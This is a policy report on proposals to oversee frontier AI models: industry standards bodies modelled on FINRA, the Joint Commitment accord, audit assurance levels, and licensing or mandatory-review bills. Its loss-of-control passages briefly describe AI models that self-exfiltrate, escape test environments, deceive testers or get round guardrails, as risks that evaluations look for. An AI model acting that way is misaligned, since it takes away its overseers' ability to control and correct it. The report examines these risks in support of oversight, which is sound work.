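# Industry Rating Bodies and Government Licensing for Advanced AI Models

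## What rating bodies, licences and pre-release reviews are

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and in the United States they largely decide for themselves what to do about the results. Proposals to give that decision to someone else take two forms. In one, AI companies set up and fund a body that examines or grades their models. In the other, a government examines the models itself or forbids companies to release them without its permission. People on all sides use "rating", "certification", "review" and "licensing" loosely, so this section first defines these terms and explains what the examiners are supposed to look for.

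### Frontier models and the three risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The policy debate took much of its vocabulary from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines the term more narrowly, as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are examples.) The word "could" is deliberate, because the proposed rules would apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. As a first approximation, the paper suggests counting every model trained with more than some very large amount of computing power, but it concedes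 that the definition is too loose for a regulator to use as it stands.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred computer-security puzzles and count how many it solves. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts or extra training. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

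Three dangers dominate the debate. The first is cyber-offence, the use of a model to attack computer systems. For example, a user might give a model the code of a widely used program and get back an unknown flaw and a working program to exploit it. Anderljung and colleagues saw the potential for this in models that already helped programmers find bugs. They added that the same ability could end up favouring defenders, provided they patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

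The early evidence of misuse in *Frontier AI Regulation* was chemical, although the usual example of biological misuse is a person without laboratory training who makes a pathogen by following a model's instructions. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for maximally toxic molecules, and it returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system was too narrow to meet the paper's definition of frontier AI. In a more relevant example, another group connected a language model to the internet and to a remotely controlled laboratory. In some cases the model did not refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

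Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an early example at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. SecurityWeek reported that he proposed safeguards against models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy themselves onto computers the developer does not control. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether models would develop this way, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. By August 2026 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier was treating loss of control as a present risk. His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists models that escape their test environments and cites British government testing on how frontier models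 may pursue long-term goals through unsanctioned behaviour.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to assess an AI model before release, whereas most products come before a regulator only after something goes wrong. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in wide use, and models spread. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take them back. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted assessors to re-examine models after release, since new tools and techniques can raise a model's abilities.

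### Who judges, and what follows from a bad verdict

Two questions sort the proposals: who judges the model, and what happens to the company if the verdict is bad.

| Design | Who judges | What follows from a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary rating | A rating body, which publishes a grade on a fixed scale | The public sees a poor grade; the company may release the model anyway |
| Certification by an industry standards body | The body that wrote the requirements, or auditors it approves | The company goes without the certificate and may lose customers or contracts |
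| Self-regulatory organisation under a public supervisor | An industry-funded body, with a government agency above it | Fines, suspension or expulsion; expulsion can end the business if the law makes membership compulsory |
| Mandatory review without power to block | A government office, or an assessor it accepts | The company and the government learn of the danger; the company still decides on release |
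| Licence | A government agency | The company may not lawfully train or release the model |

"Pre-release review", the loosest of the common terms, covers any examination of a model before the developer releases it, whether or not the examiner can stop the release. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation instead checks whether a company's safety claims are accurate and its practices are sound, which may or may not involve testing a model.

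Whether a body rates or licenses is a separate choice from whether government or industry runs it, although the debate often conflates the two. The US road-safety agency, for example, gives new cars one to five stars for crash protection, and a car with a poor score stays on sale. A public office could grade AI models in the same way without blocking any of them. A private body can also hold something very close to a licensing power if the law forbids firms to trade without its approval.

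A single design can also move between rows of the table. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States. Once that condition took effect, the voluntary certificate would in effect become a licence.

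### Expertise, independence and enforcement

Labels aside, any of these designs can work or fail, and three tests separate the good versions from the bad.

Expertise means having the staff, access and methods to find a danger. Nguyen and colleagues see problems with all three. The people who can test frontier models are concentrated in private companies. Outsiders see a model only at its developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Benchmarks can't distinguish between models that have reached the top score, and testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results. An industry body has its best claim to expertise in staff, since its members employ the specialists. Frazier finds existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging the companies' remedies.

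An assessor is independent when its verdict does not depend on the money or favour of the firm it judges. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company that wants a grade pays the grader, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. Nguyen and colleagues regard those agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis, as the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Dependence on favour is harder to see. An assessor that a company can shut out of its next model has a reason to be lenient about this one, even if no money changes hands, and so does an official who hopes to work for the company later. Government regulators can also come to serve the firms they are meant to supervise, a process called regulatory capture.

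Enforcement means that a bad verdict changes what the firm does. A legal ban is the obvious way to do this, though a statutory power has no effect if officials never dare to use it. A published grade can also work if large customers or insurers refuse to deal with a company that scores badly.

The tests affect one another, most clearly in the case of access. An assessor without guaranteed access loses expertise because it sees less, and loses independence because it has to stay on good terms with the company to see anything. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put several years of funding and model access into the same agreement, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either one.

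### How FINRA works

Hassabis named as his template the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers under a federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story that appeared in Claims Journal, reported that the Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator of that kind. How useful such a regulator would be depends on which of FINRA's features it adopts.

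FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, not-for-profit organisation that oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals. Its authority comes from federal law. Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the SEC register an association of brokers and dealers only after determining that the association can enforce the securities laws and its own rules against its members. The association's rules must spread fees equitably, provide a fair disciplinary procedure, and punish violations with appropriate sanctions, from censure and fines to expulsion. To protect competitors, the law requires the association to admit any registered broker that applies, with narrow exceptions, and bars it from fixing commissions or placing needless burdens on competition. A body of rival AI companies that decided which models could be sold would raise the same concern about competition.

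FINRA membership is formally voluntary, but anyone who wants to operate a brokerage must join, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra*. WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, a law firm alert, explains that federal law turns FINRA's membership decisions into legal prohibitions, so an expelled firm can no longer trade securities at all. Most of FINRA's power comes from this legal backing. It can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry, and in 2025 it used all of these sanctions, including the expulsion of one firm.

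A federal appeals court recently narrowed FINRA's power to expel members. In November 2024 it held that FINRA may not expel Alpine Securities, a member firm, in an expedited proceeding before the SEC has had the chance to review the case in full. According to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, the court thought Alpine likely to win under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far a private body may wield public power without government supervision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact for now but still open to challenge, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). An AI body that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would face the same objection, which Frazier's paper discusses.

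FINRA's money comes from the industry, not from taxpayers. In 2025 it had operating revenue of $1.66 billion. About 60 percent came from regulatory fees, some of which rise and fall with the industry's trading and income, and the rest came from charges for services and from contract work, largely for other regulators. FINRA must make a formal filing with the SEC to add any new fee. Fines came to only $74.2 million that year, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* (2026), and FINRA keeps them in a separate account for listed purposes such as investor education. In its budget summary, FINRA (2026) assumes that no fine money will be available to support capital projects, so it has no financial need to punish firms. It also has little financial reason to be lenient, because its fees come from thousands of firms and brokers can't switch to another FINRA the way bond issuers can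 switch rating agencies. If the law made membership compulsory, a body funded by three or six AI companies would also be protected from members leaving for a rival, but it would still depend heavily on each company's fees.

The board is the most contested part. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) gives it 22 to 25 seats, with one for the chief executive, ten for the industry and 11 to 14 for public members. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), a public member may have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation. The statute requires only "one or more" directors from outside the industry. The public majority originated in a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the Nasdaq market and had let dealers there unduly influence its regulatory work. The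 SEC ordered the association to bring in independent members.

In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that public majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the proposed board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones, while the audit committee would keep a public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when the association sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that a board with more industry members would draw better on industry expertise. AI planners cite the board's public majority as FINRA's safeguard against capture, but the request shows that the SEC can relax it without a new act of Congress.

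The SEC oversees FINRA, including its budget, governance and pay. It examines FINRA regularly and approves its rules, generally after public comment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews the SEC's oversight every three years. Some critics doubt that this arrangement is self-regulation. Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* argues that the bodies that merged into FINRA in 2007 were true self-regulators and that FINRA is not. A Mercatus Center paper, *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, goes further, arguing that FINRA is not properly accountable to either the industry or the public. If they are right, a "FINRA for AI" would be much closer to a government regulator than the phrase "industry-run" suggests.

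The daily work also differs. FINRA's staff examine member firms, watch trading for signs of manipulation and set qualification exams for brokers. They check conduct against written rules. An AI body would have to discover what a new product can do, using methods that are still unsettled. It would also hold secrets that are themselves national security assets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced such information.

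### How the dispute began

Licensing entered the American debate through an AI company when Altman, at the May 2023 hearing, proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems. The agency could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in Cheddar's *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft writing in their own names, called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but unlikely to be enough. It proposed standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were building, and a way to make companies comply. To enforce compliance, it considered a supervisor with power to punish, and licences for deployment and perhaps for development. A legal literature on licensing followed,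 and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists several early works.

Meanwhile, companies made pledges that no regulator enforced. In July 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to let internal and external experts test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

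In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted the tone with that of his earlier testimony. The idea of an outside judge returned in 2026, though the companies would largely build it themselves. Six of them signed the Joint Commitment, a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

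## What the industry-run plans of 2026 provide

None of the plans that AI companies backed in 2026 would grade models on a fixed scale, so none would create a rating body in the strict sense. Hassabis proposed a body that would test models and, in time, pass or fail them. SAFA would mainly write standards and set qualifications for auditors, and its planners were still debating whether it should test models too. Under the Joint Commitment, each company checks its own work and hires an outside auditor. The White House considered a regulator similar to Hassabis's proposed body, but that plan stalled.

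| | Hassabis proposal | White House version | SAFA | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not settled | Third parties, perhaps SAFA itself | Each company, then an outside auditor |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Not settled | Not announced | Each company |
| Who governs | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | A new regulator reporting to the SEC | Leaders not yet named; no government oversight | Each company's board |
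| Who must take part | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Not settled | Nobody; membership rules undecided | Nobody; six companies signed |
| What follows from failure | Nothing specified at first; later, no US release | Not settled | Not announced | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |
| What it produces | A pass or a fail | Not settled | Standards and auditor qualifications | Auditors' reports to the board |

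### The Hassabis proposal

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes that the standards body decide which models count as frontier-class. The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests that give comparable scores) and set thresholds on them. Any model that reached the thresholds would qualify, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Weaker models, for instance from startups or universities, would be exempt. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested computing power as a rough threshold. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it.

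Hassabis's window for submitting a model, "up to 30 days before release", has a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that submitted its model a week before launch would comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the window as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter requirement.

The tests would cover cyber-offence, biological threats and other high-risk fields. For models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, testers could also look for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails, which are both relevant to loss of control. The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. Early on, it would design the tests in consultation with the companies it assesses, so they would have a fair idea of what the tests contained. Later it would write its own tests and keep them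 from the companies, so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. In the essay he says the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but he doesn't specify its balance. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he envisaged an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

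Review would start as voluntary and become compulsory once the testing had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would judge this, what evidence would satisfy them, or what result would count as a pass. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards. Compulsory review would probably need an act of Congress. Kahn points out that Congress has explicitly authorised only the SEC, which regulates securities, to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations.

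The plan ties review to release, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research would have no reason to submit it. Kahn raises a similar problem abroad, since a government that built a model for its armed forces would not care about access to the US market.

Among rivals, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box publicly endorsed the plan, and Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, opposed anything resembling a licence, but he thought the plan had merit and preferred it to direct federal regulation. The heads of the leading companies still disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Altman wanted a US-led international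 forum that would certify countries and companies.

Some critics faulted the template itself, FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it, Kahn reports, and Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors. It labelled none in the first year it had this power, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may have some interest in finding fault, but the count of zero does not depend on its judgement.

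### How the White House version stalled

The Bloomberg story in Claims Journal gave the first account of the administration's own plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and in July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Earlier that summer, officials had intervened case by case to hold back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies had objected. The plan would have replaced these interventions with a regulator reporting to the SEC. It would also have given Wall Street firms, which feared AI-driven cyberattacks, a role in setting the standards. The other plans give no comparable role to the likely victims of a dangerous model.

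By September the effort had stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, says that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia then publicly opposed. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, draws on the same reporting but emphasises that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible, since public opposition from such prominent executives would have strengthened the sceptics in government.

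Many people were sceptical, including Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Sacks, who said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears were "becoming a panic". According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

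On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to a single outlet. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

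By 李's account, SAFA would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary pledges into specific requirements;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, an office in the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources that frontier models now require. Some wanted to add to CAISI's tests. The group had not settled how to divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

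Several former officials were under discussion for the roles of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 also lists Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

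These candidates would bring political influence, and Barnes and Christiano also have expertise in testing models. Their independence is less certain, since Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would tie him to one of the companies whose models SAFA's standards would cover.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments, although its standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a threshold that SAFA itself would set. Stan adds that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers, even though the companies describe it as modeled on FINRA. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business because federal law backs its decisions. SAFA would have no such legal backing and no supervisor, and its founders could presumably leave if they disliked a finding.

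No launch had been reported by early December 2026. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry body whose founders included the same three companies, doubted that another organisation would help. 李 paraphrases this person as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA story, Trump signed a two-page accord at the White House with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other accounts call it the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term for AI that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt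 that day.

Zuckerberg, who had opposed the draft order, was the accord's main author. He reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Huang signed it too, so both men accepted voluntary commitments after resisting new government measures. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

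The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
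2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than Hassabis's proposal in one respect, because its controls apply during training and could catch a dangerous model months before anyone considers releasing it. But the company's own directors have the final say. No outsider can delay a model, and the accord creates no new legal duty. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

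Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other", as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, instead sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Companies do have a motive to expose their rivals' failures, especially if one company's accident could lead to regulation of them all, but the accord's four layers give them no view into their rivals' models.

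The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carried the first report, by Semafor, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule from the White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It makes a weaker commitment on the independent board committee, which it will only "aim" to convene by that date.

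The schedule commits the companies to hire auditors but sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Companies will also choose their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls being audited, and probably before SAFA exists to say who is qualified. The first auditors may therefore have to agree with their clients on which standards to apply.

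### What an outside audit can establish

A promise to hire an auditor does little to specify how thorough the audit will be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale grades the audit, not the company, so a high level means that readers can put more trust in the auditor's conclusions, whether they are favorable to the company or not.

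| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can speak to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
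| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims on trust | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to verify claims without trusting the company | Whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internals, records of how the company trained it and divided its computing power, governance records such as minutes, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a company might show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over.

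Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because testing a single model can miss much of the danger. A thief can steal a model that passed every test, and a model can do harm inside the company that built it. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A finding could be out of date within days if the developer adjusts the model or the software around it.

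The published commitment does not specify an audit level, so a company could meet the December deadline with an audit at AAL-1 or below. Even at AAL-2, the highest level anyone can now deliver, an auditor could not rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They would also standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. Under the SAFA plan, by contrast, a body founded by three of the audited companies would decide who may audit them. Some of the paper's many contributors also have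 an interest in the outcome, since they work for METR or Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could gain work from the proposal. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

Nguyen and two colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work. Two of the three have held senior government AI posts, at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They list five questions that the Hassabis proposal leaves open.

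The first concern is independence. A public majority on the board may not be enough, because its members' interests can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities, a process called "composition drift". The second concern is national security. A body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it would become an extension of them without their protections. If it kept too much distance, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them.

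The three questions concern access and talent, measurement, and legitimacy. On measurement, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a certificate issued on one day is of little use for judging a system that changes the next. They would rather certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and have the rating body state openly that its early findings are provisional. On legitimacy, allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

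Their main remedy is to split the work into three parts, each with its own organisation and funding. Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no industry funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, which would make results from different testers comparable. This could perhaps be done through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. They suggest, for example, pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

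The split would stop a company from buying influence over the definition of safety, while still using its money and engineers where they do the least harm. By contrast, SAFA's founders would reportedly write the standards, qualify the auditors and perhaps run tests. But Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the neutral funding, and they concede that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

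They also propose that anyone could read the unclassified ratings, the company would receive confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see classified details of what a model can do. They come closer to proposing a public rating than any of the other plans, but they do not describe the rating scale.

### Market entry and antitrust

A testing regime designed by the largest developers could also protect them from competition. They already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios observed that startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder, and that critics feared regulatory capture. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails. "The dispute is over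 who writes them", he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times. Cohere competes with the companies he accused, but that doesn't invalidate the question of who should write the rules.

The cartel charge also raises a legal question under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can often lawfully agree on technical standards. An agreement to delay new models is more open to challenge, and Hassabis would let his body coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger called for one. Government supervision can reduce that legal risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A federally supervised body might win similar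 protection if Congress gave its supervisor comparable powers, but SAFA has no supervisor and could not make that argument.

Hassabis's main reply to the worry about market entry is to exempt models below the frontier, so a startup with a modest model would face no tests or fees. Any organisation could join the frontier group by building a good enough model, and he expects the label to carry prestige. Open-source developers would also have seats on the board. These provisions answer much of the complaint about cost. They help an open-weight developer less once it reaches the threshold, because Hassabis also expects developers to help fix serious flaws found after release, and nobody can recall weights already on other people's computers. Gomez's question about who writes the rules also remains, especially for SAFA, whose three founders would shape the standards before anyone else joined.

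The exemption may also reduce safety. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be present in open-source models beyond any government's control. His body would update its thresholds as AI improves. If it raised them in step with the best models, an open model about a year behind them could have those capabilities and still be exempt from review. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, which leaves a similar gap. A fixed threshold, set at the point where a model becomes dangerous, would close that gap. But as the technology spread, it would apply to more and more of the small developers the exemption is meant to spare.

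## What the bills for licensing and mandatory review provide

Under the Joint Commitment, a company may still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous. Legislators, advocacy groups and some of the AI companies have proposed laws that would change this. Their proposals differ most in what officials could do after a bad result. They range from letting a government office examine a model and recommend safeguards to requiring companies to get permission even to train one. None of the proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026.

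| Proposal | Strongest power over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Examine it before release | Company proposal of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict it in an emergency | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised |
| SAFE AI Act | Stop it in an emergency | Outline of November 2026; sponsors still drafting the text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shut it down or restrict it | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
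| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Block its release | Senators negotiating in September 2026; no text published then |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a judge to suspend its release or use | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Keep it off the market until it meets safety criteria | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse to approve its release | Introduced in the Senate in December 2026 |
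| ASSURE Act (California) | Suspend its training, use or release | Introduced in December 2026 |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Forbid its development | Announced by Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 |

### Review without the power to block

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

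Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined these terms for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. She concluded that the requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. If five companies submit models at once and CAISI can finish only two evaluations before the deadline, the other three models can legally go on sale unexamined. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or changing what happens when it runs late, for instance by giving it a limited extension.

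The blueprint partly addresses concerns about CAISI's readiness, because it would make evaluation compulsory only after CAISI had built up enough expertise and capacity. But an office with enough staff for one year's releases may fall behind the next year. Khan also grants that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor stand between a company and the public. She thinks public disclosure, backed by liability for severe harm, could work for most risks, but neither would undo the damage from the worst ones.

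The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Khan doubts that computing power would be the main constraint with that budget, since testing a model takes far less of it than training one. She expects more trouble hiring specialists, whom AI companies can pay more, and building facilities for classified work.

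Khan also found that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, liability and whistleblowers all depend on the term. Such gaps can last for years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

### Emergency orders

Several bills would let companies launch models without permission but give officials the power to stop a dangerous one. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they took it from the much longer Great American AI Act only seven weeks after releasing that draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and shows that it is before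 the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

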